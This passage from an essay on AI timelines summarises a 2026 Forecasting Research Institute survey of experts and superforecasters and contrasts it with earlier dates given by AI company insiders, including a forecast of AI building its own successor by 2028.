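The Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May, it asked a panel of experts about a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting events. With the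 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century included, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The institute warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

People inside the AI companies tend to give earlier dates. *The Decoder* reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. OpenAI's date for an automated AI researcher, March 2028, is a target, like Yudkowsky's 2010. Vinge's limit of 2030 is between the two Metaculus dates and twenty years before the experts' median.
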